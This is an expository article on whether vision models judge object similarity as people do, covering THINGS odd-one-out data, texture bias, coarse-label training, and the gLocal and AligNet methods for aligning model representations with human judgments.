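### Why "perceptual similarity" can mislead

Papers often describe free judgments in words that suggest appearance. Mahner and colleagues call the THINGS choices "human visual similarity judgments", although they found that semantic dimensions dominate those choices. Mukherjee and Rogers call judgments that category largely explains "human perceptual similarity". Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026), in *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, call the human data used to train vision models "visual similarity judgements".

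These names make some sense because the participants were looking at pictures, but they don't specify which properties people compared. A reader could easily take "perceptual similarity" to mean similarity in appearance.

Calling the THINGS judgments perceptual can lead people to use them for the wrong task. Engineers who want software to find lamps of matching shape and colour might train a model on them. The model may learn that lamps belong with other household things, but the judgments contain no comparisons between two lamps. The label can also lead readers to misinterpret a model's improvement at some task after training on THINGS. They may conclude that information about appearance helped, when the improvement could have come from information about what the objects are or how they are used.

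Calling the judgments "conceptual" would also be wrong, because they reflect colour and shape too, and some of the semantic dimensions may depend partly on looks. It is more accurate to describe them as free odd-one-out choices among photographs of varied objects, which is how researchers collected them.

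## Which similarity do vision models learn from ordinary training?

Asked to pick the odd one out from photographs of a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people choose the starfish, while most vision models choose the cat. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe this example from Google DeepMind research and explain that the models respond more to superficial features, such as background colour and texture. The researchers found the same kind of error in many models, including some trained with labels and some without.

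Ordinary training gives vision models a good deal of information about what kind of thing an object is, but appearance affects how similar objects are in their representations more than it affects people's judgments of similarity. People and models often agree, and both reliably leave out the cake when shown a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake. But Lampinen and Greff point out that a model that can identify hundreds of makes of car may still miss what a car has in common with an aeroplane, even though both are large metal vehicles.

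### What the usual targets reward

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its loss, which measures how far its output is from the training target. For vision models, the target is usually a label, a caption or another copy of the same image.

ImageNet contains over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, including lemon, banana and tennis ball. A network trained to classify them gives every label a probability, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct one. If it gives a photograph of a lemon 70% for "lemon", 20% for "banana" and 10% for "tennis ball", the loss is −log 0.7 = 0.36. Swapping the probabilities for "banana" and "tennis ball" doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't reward the network for treating a banana as more like a lemon than a tennis ball is.

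**Captions.** OpenAI's CLIP learned from photographs and their captions. One network turns images into lists of numbers, and another does the same for captions. Training takes a batch of pairs and rewards the networks for matching each image to its own caption. For image i, the loss is:

−log [exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ)]

Here s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and the constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The full loss also matches each caption to its image. In an invented batch of three image-caption pairs, a lemon photograph scores 0.9 with its own caption, 0.6 with the banana's and 0.1 with a racket's. With τ = 1, the loss is 0.78. If the score with the banana's caption falls to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.64. Training therefore favors moving the lemon photograph away from the banana's caption.

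**Altered copies.** Self-supervised training uses neither labels nor captions. A program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and the network learns to place the copies close together. In contrastive methods such as SimCLR, the loss has the same form as CLIP's, with the second copy in place of the caption. Every other photograph in the batch counts as a wrong answer, whether it shows the banana or another lemon.

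None of these targets directly rewards a network for placing a lemon near a banana, and the last two can penalise it. Conceptual similarity can still emerge indirectly. A feature that separates fruit from vehicles helps with many labels, so lemons and bananas may share it. Captions for both fruits are also likely to include words such as "kitchen" and "slice", which makes the captions, and so the images, harder to push apart.

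Photographs also show where things are found. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 11 networks in which objects that belong together, such as bicycles and helmets, had more similar representations than unrelated objects. The networks may have learned this partly from backgrounds. If so, backgrounds are sometimes useful, even though they misled models about the fox and the cat. A background can show an object's typical location as well as an irrelevant patch of colour.

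### The target matters more than the size of the model

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how these targets affect agreement with people. They used each model's representations to choose the odd one out in triplets from THINGS, then counted how often the choice matched a person's. Guessing would score 33%. The noise ceiling was about 67%, estimated from 1,000 triplets with 25 answers each.

A model's agreement with people had almost no relation to its accuracy at labelling ImageNet photographs (correlation 0.099) or to its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Agreement varied considerably with the training target, even among networks with the same architecture, but architecture made little difference when the target was the same. The findings were similar on two other sets of images, which people had arranged on a screen instead of judging in threes.

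Models trained on captions, or on larger and more varied collections of labelled images, generally agreed with people better than models trained on ImageNet. Among self-supervised models, SimCLR and another contrastive method agreed with people better than three methods that only bring copies together, although those three were better at labelling ImageNet photographs. The contrastive methods' advantage is a little surprising, since they push lemons and bananas apart. One possible explanation is that they push everything else apart too, and separate visibly similar fruits less than unrelated objects.

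Training on more varied images does not always make networks agree more with people. Networks trained on EcoSet, a collection of photographs designed to bring networks closer to human perception, agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet did.

Agreement also depended on the objects. Models represented food and animals well but did worse with objects linked by sport or royalty, especially if the models had been trained only on ImageNet. Networks that rely on appearance would be expected to show this pattern, because animals tend to look alike, while a racket and a ball are similar mainly in how and where they are used. But appearance can't explain every difference. Models trained on captions did well overall but were among the worst for vehicles.

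Even after the researchers adjusted the representations to fit people's choices, the best models reached only 60–61.5%. These models scored about the same although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data alone would close the gap. The models are several years old, but the study is still good evidence that better labelling doesn't automatically bring a model's similarities closer to people's.

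### The visual bias

A model's accuracy doesn't show which properties it relies on, so Mahner and colleagues applied the odd-one-out task to VGG-16, a network trained to label ImageNet photographs. They used the dot products of its representations to generate choices for 20 million triplets of THINGS photographs, then fitted an embedding to these choices using the same method as for people's choices. The resulting embedding had 70 dimensions, about as many as the human one.

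The two experts who rated the human dimensions also rated the network's, and judged a larger share of them to be visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same bias. In VGG-16 it was stronger in the earlier layers, which makes sense because a network builds up information about kinds of object gradually across its layers.

CLIP, another of the networks, was trained on captions, the most conceptual of the usual training targets. It had a smaller visual bias than VGG-16, but the bias was still there. Mahner and colleagues suggest that more varied data or training on both images and text could reduce it further, but CLIP differed from VGG-16 in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the captions.

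The bias is easy to miss in an overall score. Similarities from VGG-16's embedding correlated at 0.55 with those from people's, which many researchers would call moderate agreement. Yet the network often made the same choice as people on a different basis. One of its dimensions seemed to stand for animals, like one of the human dimensions, but some animals scored very low on it and some cages and pieces of mesh scored high. This may be because photographs of animals often include bars and wire, or because fur has a texture somewhat like mesh. Another dimension seemed to represent string but also responded to things that were not string-like, possibly because they were thin and curvy.

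Such mistakes make no difference for most triplets. Given a dog, a horse and a lorry, a dimension for "animals and mesh" gives the same answer as a dimension for animals. The two differ only on a triplet such as a dog, a fish and a birdcage. A model can therefore agree with people on a broad sample of objects and still group unusual ones by appearance.

### What different models have in common

This result seems at first to conflict with *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026). The study compared 162 models trained on labels, captions, altered copies of images and other tasks, and found that what the models share is mostly conceptual.

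The researchers gave each model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each object in THINGS, and calculated the similarity of every pair. They reduced each model's similarities to 50 dimensions, for a total of 8,100 across all the models. They then matched each model's dimensions one to one with every other model's and measured how well the matched dimensions agreed. A dimension has high universality if the same photographs score highly on it in many models. Universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, where 1 would mean that every model had exactly the same dimension.

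Online participants looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and said what the photographs had in common. They could find no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but only 4% of the most shared. They called 80% of the most shared dimensions semantic or both semantic and visual.

A second test, which did not depend on participants' impressions, checked whether photographs of the same kind of object had similar scores on a dimension. All 12 photographs of lemons should have similar scores if the dimension stands for a kind of object, but their scores should vary if it stands for a yellow background. For the most shared tenth of dimensions, 78% of the variation in scores was between kinds of object, compared with 29% for the least shared tenth.

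However, each model also has visual or uninterpretable dimensions of its own, and these affected its similarities (for example, whether a lemon is closer to a banana or a ball) as much as the many conceptual dimensions it shares with other models. This removes most of the conflict with the earlier study. The researchers correctly predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices from the more shared half of each model's dimensions, and 37% from the other half.

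"Conceptual" may be too strong a word for some of the shared dimensions. Members of a basic category tend to have the same shape, as Rosch and colleagues found, so a dimension on which all lemons score the same could reflect their oval outline. The 162 models also learned mostly from photographs people had taken of things that interest them. Mahner, Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their models lean towards tasks people find useful.

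They found that neither architecture, nor target, nor training data explained universality across the models. The target may still matter, because some of the comparisons were small. One covered only ten self-supervised networks, and although contrastive methods scored higher, the difference was not statistically significant. A larger comparison covered 25 networks with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs for different tasks. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise from images had the fewest. This fits the finding by Muttenthaler and colleagues that the target matters.

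### Models that answer in words

Many of the best-known AI systems that accept images are now multimodal language models, which can answer questions about a photograph. In 2025, Du and colleagues tested whether such systems group the objects in THINGS as people do. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) report in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that the study collected choices from ChatGPT-3.5, which works only with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images.

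Du and colleagues fitted a 66-dimensional embedding to each set of choices. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret and included semantic ones, such as "animal-related", and perceptual ones, such as "fine-grained pattern". Both models' embeddings agreed closely with the human one and with activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

ChatGPT-3.5's agreement can't have come from looking at photographs. Text describes what things are for, where people keep them and what kind of thing they are, so a model can learn much of the structure in people's choices without any images. (Text also describes looks, as Martin and colleagues found with word2vec.)

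The result for Gemini is harder to compare with the others in this section because Du and colleagues used the model's answers, while the studies of VGG-16 and the 162 models used distances between representations. A multimodal model might identify a fox, a cat and a starfish and then choose based on what it has learned about those words. Its answer could match a person's even if the part that processes images places the fox near the starfish. The distances matter more than the answers for an application that uses image representations to search for similar pictures. Both models are several generations old, so newer ones may agree with people more closely.

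### Too visual, yet poor at shape

Many studies have found that vision models are worse than people at recognising shapes, which might seem surprising if the models rely on appearance more than people do.

The best-known evidence comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018). A CNN, or convolutional neural network, detects patterns in small patches of an image and combines them layer by layer. Geirhos and colleagues used software to give an object in one picture the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People who saw hundreds of these images almost always identified the object by its shape, while four networks tended to identify it by its texture (Quanta Magazine, *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, 2019).

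Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found a similar weakness when they tested networks on silhouettes filled with the texture of another object. The overall shape had some effect on how a network classified artefacts, but little or none on how it classified animals.

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much larger comparison in the journal *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks. Some of the altered pictures were:

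- black silhouettes, which keep the overall shape but have no details inside it;
- patches of texture, such as fur, without an outline;
- many small copies of an object packed together, which keep its details but destroy the overall outline.

None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and all of them did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. Voss (2026) reports in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* that the team considers the problem structural rather than a matter of too little data. Given the number and variety of networks, the weakness is unlikely to be specific to one design, but a comparison of existing networks can't rule out that a different kind of training would remove it.

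Researchers still disagree about why networks rely on texture. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) blames the architecture of convolutional networks and argues that more data will not help. But Muttenthaler and colleagues cite several studies in which networks relied less on texture after training on altered images or larger collections. Training clearly has some effect, but it has not brought networks up to the human level.

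*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) calls the choice between shape and texture artificial and argues that robust vision needs to combine local texture with the overall arrangement of parts. A network can also favor texture and still be able to use shape. If it classifies the cat with elephant skin as an elephant, it might have information about both animals but give the skin more weight.

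*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) measured shape and texture recognition separately. When the images had no shading to show depth, five leading networks correctly named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People were right in 87% of trials when asked for the shape and 56% when asked for the texture. The tests differed because nobody told the networks which one to name. But even if every correct texture answer had been a correct shape answer, the networks would have been right about shape in only about 62% of trials, still fewer than people. At least in this test, a texture preference alone can't explain why the networks did worse at shape.

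A network can rely too much on visual properties and still be poor at recognising shape. Colour, texture, background and the edges in a small patch are all visual properties, and a network can use them to group images without using the object's overall outline. Mahner and colleagues found dimensions in VGG-16 for round, boxy and tube-like objects, so networks represent simple shapes to some extent, but giving similar numbers to round objects is much easier than recognising a butterfly from its silhouette.

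The two problems also need different solutions. Greater sensitivity to overall shape would probably help with the fox, the cat and the starfish, because the fox and the cat both have four legs and a tail. It would make things worse with the lemon, the tennis ball and the banana if the aim is to group objects by kind, because the lemon's outline is closer to the ball's than to the banana's. A network that matched people perfectly on silhouettes could still place the lemon next to the ball.

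### Eight classes instead of a thousand

If broad kinds matter so much in people's free judgments, training a model on broad kinds might be a simpler way to match those judgments. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* by changing the number of classes while keeping the network and the photographs the same.

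They mostly let an existing network define the classes. The method works as follows.

1. Pass all the ImageNet photographs through a trained network, such as CLIP, and record their representations.
2. Find the direction in which the representations vary most (the first principal component). Divide the photographs at the median, so that half get a 1 and half a 0.
3. Do the same for the direction with the next most variation, and so on. Three divisions give each photograph a code such as 101, and there are 2³ = 8 possible codes.
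4. Train a new network from scratch to predict the codes from the photographs.

The new network receives only the codes, not the old network's internal numbers. With CLIP as the source, the first division separated natural objects from manufactured ones. The second had big cats at one extreme and fruit on branches at the other.

Mehta and Bonner then used RSA to compare the new networks with the embedding fitted to people's choices in THINGS. Networks trained on eight classes matched this embedding substantially better than the same network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet labels. The match was better for 82% of individual objects and, on average, for each of ten broad groups. The gain was largest for living things and smallest for body parts and clothing.

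The advantage of coarse training also appeared in three newer architectures. Coarse training on 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the total, still beat 1,000-label training on the full set. The eight-class network scored higher than CLIP and DINOv3, a large self-supervised model, although Mehta and Bonner did not test whether that lead was statistically significant.

Coarse training changed how the representations were organised. The researchers tested whether the 1,000-label network contained the same broad divisions, hidden under finer detail, by keeping only the main directions of variation in each network and comparing them again. Even with the detail removed, the coarsely trained network agreed with people better whenever they kept three or more directions.

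The codes from CLIP have a drawback as evidence, because they may contain knowledge that CLIP gained from captions. Mehta and Bonner therefore made another eight classes by hand, using three distinctions:

- natural or artificial;
- small or large in real life, where small things fit in a hand;
- usually indoors or usually outdoors.

A language model sorted the 1,000 ImageNet categories into classes based on their names, and the researchers checked and corrected the classes. Training on these classes also produced better agreement with THINGS than training on the 1,000 labels, though the agreement was slightly weaker than with the CLIP classes. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on taking classes from another network.

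All three distinctions are conceptual by the definitions used here. The first concerns an object's kind, the second its real size, which a viewer often has to know already, and the third its typical location. The photographs still contain clues to each, such as sky behind outdoor things, and these clues are the only information the network has. Training on these distinctions changes which visible differences are useful to the network. A lemon and a banana are both natural and small, so if they also share a location, they get the same label, and here the target directly rewards treating them alike. The tennis ball belongs to a different class because it is artificial, even though it is round and yellow.

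A few broad classes help only if they divide the images usefully. Networks trained on classes made from raw pixels, which mainly reflect brightness, contrast and the rough layout of colours, matched activity in high-level visual areas of human and monkey brains less well than an untrained network. Networks trained on classes made from the other networks' representations matched the same brain data at least as well as those trained on the 1,000 labels, in some cases with as few as eight classes. Networks trained on classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns from general to specific, beat those trained on the 1,000 labels on THINGS only when there were ten or more classes.

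The strong scores partly reflect what THINGS measures. Its triplets mostly mix different kinds of thing, which favours a network organised into broad kinds. The RSA comparison also averaged all the photographs of each object, so a network could lose much of the detail that distinguishes one lemon from another without scoring lower. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising specific things needs more than a handful of classes, and suggest training on broad classes first and finer ones afterwards.

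## What changes when a model is trained on conceptual similarity?

Training a network on a few broad labels brings it closer to people's judgments indirectly. A more direct approach is to train it on those judgments. The main studies use the odd-one-out choices in THINGS. People made these choices largely by what kind of thing each object was, so the training target is mostly conceptual similarity, with some similarity in appearance.

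Training a model on conceptual similarity makes its similarities much more like people's, especially across broad categories, and usually helps it learn new categories from a few examples. But the gains researchers have measured concern what kind of thing an object is, not its use or location. Much of the practical benefit comes from copying a stronger model rather than from people's judgments.

### Fitting a model to people's choices

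The simplest method leaves the network as it is and adjusts the list of numbers it produces. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, gave each number its own weight:

s(x, y) = Σ wₖ xₖ yₖ

Researchers took the lists of numbers, x and y, that a trained network produced for two objects, and chose the weights on those numbers that best reproduced people's similarity judgments. If one number separates fruit from sports equipment, giving it more weight brings a lemon closer to a banana.

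Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, used a more flexible version that multiplies the whole list by a matrix W and adds a constant list b, so each new number can combine all the old ones. They chose W and b to make people's choices in THINGS as probable as possible.

A plain fit of this kind raised agreement with people but damaged the model in other ways. The results for a large CLIP model were:

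| Measure | Original | Plain fit | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS | 47% | 60% | 60% |
| Images that keep their nearest neighbour | – | 12% | 76% |
| Accuracy after five examples per class | 68% | 48% | 70% |
| Anomaly detection (guessing gives 50%) | 90% | 93% | 95% |

The third row averages six tasks in which a simple classifier is given only five labelled photographs of each class. Anomaly detection means spotting images that do not belong to a given class.

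The drop from 68% to 48% is not surprising, because the THINGS judgments use one photograph for each kind of object, so keeping two photographs of dogs apart does not improve the fit. The original model was sensitive to pose, colour and the number of objects. When Muttenthaler and colleagues looked at which images ended up close together after the plain fit, it seemed to have kept only meaning.

Their solution, gLocal, adds two penalties to the loss:

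loss = (1 − α) · L(people) + α · L(neighbours) + λ · ‖W − mI‖²

L(people) is the loss from the plain fit. L(neighbours) compares each ImageNet photograph's similarities to the others before and after the change. It grows as the two sets of similarities diverge, and close neighbours count most. The last term keeps W close to mI, a matrix that multiplies every number by the same amount m and so leaves the order of similarities unchanged. The constants α and λ set the strength of the two penalties.

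gLocal agreed with people almost exactly as well as the plain fit, and the damage disappeared. Most of the repair probably came from the last term, because a version without L(neighbours) still kept the nearest neighbour for 74% of images.

The cosines of some pairs that changed a great deal show what the fit does:

| Pair | Original | Plain fit | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry, scrambled egg | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
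| Cat, traffic light | 0.71 | −0.38 | 0.02 |
| Stethoscope, wheat | 0.74 | −0.28 | 0.06 |

In the original model, a cat was slightly closer to a traffic light than curry was to scrambled egg. Both fits reversed this order, but gLocal did so mainly by moving unrelated things apart.

The benefit depended on the original model. For four networks trained only on ImageNet labels, gLocal helped with very broad categories but lowered accuracy on all three finer tasks, including texture recognition. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks never learned some of the concepts people use, which a linear fit could not add. When they fitted CLIP to deliberately wrong answers, the fit either changed nothing or made the model much worse, so the improvement depends on people's actual choices.

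### AligNet, step by step

Retraining the network itself could add concepts it lacks, but THINGS has too few photographs for this. Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful vision models retrained on so few images quickly overfit (fit those particular images too closely) and lose much of their earlier ability.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by fitting one model to people's choices and using it to generate as many new judgments as they needed. Their method, AligNet, has five steps.

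1. Take SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained to match images with text, and fit a matrix to people's choices in THINGS, with a penalty that keeps the matrix close to mI. The result is the "teacher". The fit raises its agreement with people from 44% to 62%, against a noise ceiling of 67%.
2. Pass the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs through the teacher, and divide them into 500 clusters of similar images.
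3. Pick two photographs at random from one cluster and one from another. Repeat this to make 10 million triplets.
4. Calculate the teacher's similarity for each pair in a triplet, and turn the three similarities into probabilities.
5. Fine-tune another model, the "student", so that its probabilities match the teacher's.

The only human judgments in the process are the THINGS choices used in the first step, and no person judged any of the 10 million triplets.

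An average cluster contains about 2,600 photographs, roughly as many as two ImageNet classes, so the two photographs from the same cluster probably show closely related things. The supplement to the preprint that Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) published under the same title reports tests of other ways to choose triplets. Students trained on completely random triplets were much worse at learning from a single example than those trained on triplets chosen using clusters. Using ImageNet's own classes worked as well as using clusters.

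In an experiment described in the supplement, the researchers skipped the teacher and fine-tuned students directly on THINGS. These students were nearly always worse than the original models at learning ImageNet classes from one example. They also agreed with people on THINGS less than the AligNet students did, even though they had trained on real human answers.

### Soft and hard labels

The fourth step keeps all three probabilities instead of just the teacher's choice. If knowledge and appearance count equally (w = 1/2), the similarities are 0.50 for the lemon and tennis ball, 0.83 for the lemon and banana, and 0.33 for the ball and banana. Taking the exponential of each gives 1.65, 2.30 and 1.40, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.31, 0.43 and 0.26.

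These three probabilities are a soft label. A hard label would keep only the winning pair, the lemon and banana, and record 0, 1 and 0. It would not show that the choice was close, or that the lemon and ball came second.

The student's loss is:

loss = average of Σ p · log(p/q) + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

For each triplet, p stands for the teacher's three probabilities and q for the student's. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q match and grows as they differ more. θ stands for all the student's internal numbers and θ₀ for their values before fine-tuning, so the second term discourages unnecessary changes to them.

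Here is the loss for three invented students, leaving out the second term:

| Student's probabilities (lemon–ball, lemon–banana, ball–banana) | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31, 0.43, 0.26 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.26, 0.43, 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.68 |

The hard label rewards the third student for being far too certain. It also gives the first two students the same loss, even though the second ranks the ball and banana above the lemon and ball. ImageNet labels have the same weakness.

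The teacher learned from soft labels too. Each answer in THINGS is a single choice, which doesn't show how other people would have answered. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to all the choices together and used it to estimate the probability of each answer.

### Agreement with people at three levels

To test the students on new judgments, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels. It contains odd-one-out choices by 473 people among ImageNet photographs, with five answers for each triplet. The instructions said that people could use different criteria, including meaning and appearance. There were three types of triplet:

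- **Broad:** three photographs from three different categories.
- **Fine:** three photographs from the same category.
- **Boundary:** two photographs from one category and one from another.

The table shows how often each model chose the same image as the majority of people, before and after AligNet training.

| Model and original training | Broad | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (ImageNet labels) | 40% → 67% | 51% → 59% | 92% → 94% |
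| ViT-B (ImageNet labels) | 36% → 68% | 46% → 60% | 89% → 94% |
| ViT-L (ImageNet labels) | 35% → 69% | 41% → 60% | 94% → 94% |
| CapPa (writing captions) | 43% → 66% | 49% → 60% | 70% → 93% |
| SigLIP (matching text) | 47% → 68% | 53% → 61% | 82% → 94% |
| DINOv1 (altered copies) | 52% → 66% | 63% → 63% | 90% → 94% |
| DINOv2 (altered copies) | 57% → 69% | 58% → 62% | 90% → 93% |
| People | 62% | 66% | 89% |

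On broad triplets, some of the original models did hardly better than guessing (33%), but after training all seven were above the human figure. The gains on fine triplets were smaller, and DINOv1 did not improve on them.

A model can score higher than people because the researchers compared each person's answer with the majority of the other four people, but compared the model's answer with the majority of all five. Suppose four people leave out the starfish and one leaves out the cat. Only the first four match the majority of the others, so the human score is 80%. A model that leaves out the starfish scores 100%. The students' answers were therefore closer to the majority view than a typical person's, but this doesn't mean that the students judged similarity better than people.

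The fine triplets in Levels probably reflect perceptual similarity more than conceptual similarity, although the paper calls them "fine-grained semantic". All three photographs in a triplet show the same kind of thing, such as one breed of dog, so knowing what the object is, what it is for or where it belongs can't single out one of them. People presumably relied mostly on visible differences such as pose, colour and setting.

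The researchers were surprised that training on broad comparisons helped with fine ones. They suggest that the student models combined people's broad groupings with the teacher model's more detailed information about which images are alike. In older data, where people had rated pairs from a single category, agreement rose for animals and cars, but there was no clear benefit for fruit, furniture or vegetables, possibly because THINGS contains fewer of them.

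AligNet also made the students uncertain about the same triplets as people. People took longest over broad triplets (typically 3.3 seconds, against 2.0 for boundary ones), and they took longer when they disagreed with one another. Before training, the models' uncertainty about broad triplets had little or no relation to how long people took (correlations of up to 0.18), but afterwards the correlations were about 0.5. This is to be expected of a student trained with soft labels, because the labels record how close each choice is.

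The researchers also gave the Levels triplets to two multimodal language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61% on broad triplets, 61% on fine ones and 90% on boundary ones, and the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55%, 59% and 89%. All seven students did better than both on broad triplets, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat five of them on fine ones. The comparison used a single prompt, which told the models that the images showed "different things", and neither model is still current.

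### Effects on other tasks

The researchers next tested whether the students were better at ordinary vision tasks. They trained a simple classifier on each model's representations, using one labelled photograph per class. They did this for ten image sets, including ones of birds, flowers, pets and scenes. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and image set. DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at identifying pet breeds.

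A second group of tests measured how well models perform when new images differ from the training images. For example, a classifier might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. All the students improved on all four of these tests. Broad structure should help most here, because a model that already places all dogs close together needs examples of only a few breeds to learn the category.

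The students also did better, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that people find fairly easy but models tend to get wrong. Results were mixed for blurred or noisy photographs and for drawings and sculptures, on which SigLIP became slightly worse. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, generally gained less than SigLIP, and on these robustness tests it gained almost nothing or became worse. The benefits may therefore shrink as the original models improve.

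Training on AligNet does not replace ordinary training. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a network from scratch on AligNet alone, it agreed with people on THINGS almost as well as the other student networks did. But its accuracy on ImageNet after one example per class was only 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. Like a network trained on a few broad labels, it could group objects much as people do but was not good at telling them apart.

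In one test, training on conceptual similarity had little effect on how well a model judged appearance. The researchers compared its judgments with people's judgments of which of two distorted versions of a small image patch looks more like the original. No score changed by as much as two percentage points, and most of the changes were improvements.

This is reassuring, but the test used the models' first five layers, which process simple visual patterns, while AligNet acts mainly on the last layers. An image search would normally use representations from the last layers, and the patch test doesn't show whether these still contain enough detail to find, say, a lamp of the same shape and colour.

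### Kinds, but what about uses and places?

The strongest evidence that the students learned conceptual structure is how their representations changed. The researchers sorted ImageNet photographs by their place in WordNet. After training, photographs from the same basic category were closer together, those from the same superordinate category were somewhat closer, and those from different superordinate categories were further apart. For instance, one original model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. AligNet moved them towards the other animals.

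All of this evidence concerns taxonomic similarity, and Lampinen and Greff describe the result as matching the hierarchy of human categories. WordNet arranges things by kind, so sorting photographs by WordNet category could not have revealed that a toothbrush had moved closer to a shower in the model's representations. The triplets in Levels and the tests with new breeds are also based on categories. The paper includes no test that separates typical use or location from kind, so it doesn't show whether the students improved on either.

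Models trained on people's similarity choices may have learned something about how objects are used and where they are found. People's choices in THINGS reflect use and place to some extent, and the teacher model came within five percentage points of the noise ceiling on those choices. The gLocal study offers another hint. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted CLIP to people's choices, most pairs of broad categories moved apart, but food and drink, which people consume together and keep in the kitchen, moved closer together.

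This is weak evidence, because food and drink are also similar in kind, as things that people consume. AligNet's method of building triplets may also make thematic relations harder for the student to learn. A toothbrush and a shower can form the matching pair only if the teacher has put them in the same cluster. Otherwise, their relation can affect the student only through the smaller probabilities in the soft labels.

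Researchers could test this with existing data. Kim and colleagues collected separate judgments of looks, use and place for 190 THINGS objects, and the AligNet models are public. If the student models matched the place judgments better than the original models did, even with kind and use controlled for, that would be good evidence of a gain beyond taxonomy. The teacher model learned from choices about these objects, so a stricter test would use new judgments about objects outside THINGS.

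### How much comes from people?

AligNet changes several things at once. The students learn from people's choices, but they also learn from a stronger model and from triplets chosen by clustering. To separate these influences, the researchers trained another set of students in the same way but left out the fit to THINGS, so that no human similarity judgments were involved. These are the average scores of the seven students:

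| Test | Original | Teacher without human judgments | Full AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 41.5% | 48.2% | 61.1% |
| Levels, broad | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Levels, fine | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Levels, boundary | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% |

Human judgments account for about two-thirds of the gain on THINGS and somewhat more than half of the gain on broad triplets. On fine and boundary triplets, about two-thirds of the gain came without them. The gains varied between models. DINOv2, for example, fell from 57% to 49% on broad triplets when the teacher had no human judgments, but rose to 69% when it did.

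Even the middle column reflects human influence, because SigLIP learned from text that people wrote. It shows what the THINGS choices add to a model that has already learned from language.

The researchers conclude that the improvement in learning from one example is largely due to the teacher and the training method. Adding people's judgments brought a further gain that was small but consistent across models and image sets. So human-like models are better at vision, but this finding is easy to overstate, since most of this benefit would have come from copying SigLIP even without people's judgments.

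Human judgments may matter more when the test images differ from the training images. SigLIP-So400m itself improved on such tests after fine-tuning on AligNet, and it can't have gained by copying a stronger model. However, the clustering might have contributed to the improvement.

For some models, a linear fit worked almost as well as the full procedure. This fit to THINGS, with no change to the network, raised the smaller SigLIP model from 47% to 68% on broad triplets, and AligNet added less than half a percentage point. ViT-L, trained only on ImageNet labels, went from 35% to 42% with the linear fit and to 69% with AligNet. This supports the suspicion from the gLocal study. Training on text apparently gave SigLIP most of the relevant concepts, and the linear fit only increased their weight.

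The researchers also examined where the two sets of students differed most. The ViT-B trained without human judgments moved photographs of the same kind of thing further apart, apparently because they differed in colour or style, such as when one was black and white. The researchers asked 49 people to rate how similar the content was in 200 pairs of photographs on which this version and the AligNet version of ViT-B strongly disagreed. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet version and −0.12 with the other, and every participant gave higher ratings to the pairs that AligNet had placed closer together.

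This shows that people's choices made the model more sensitive to meaning. However, participants were told to ignore superficial visual features, which favoured AligNet. If they had been asked which photographs looked more alike, the other version might have done better. A model that treats a colour photograph and a black-and-white one as nearly the same is useful for recognising tape players, but less useful for finding pictures in a matching style.

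### Whose judgments do the models learn?

Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that ideas of similarity may vary between individuals and cultures. Everyone in the Levels study was between 18 and 50, spoke fluent English and took part through the same website, so the scores don't measure how well the student models match anyone else.

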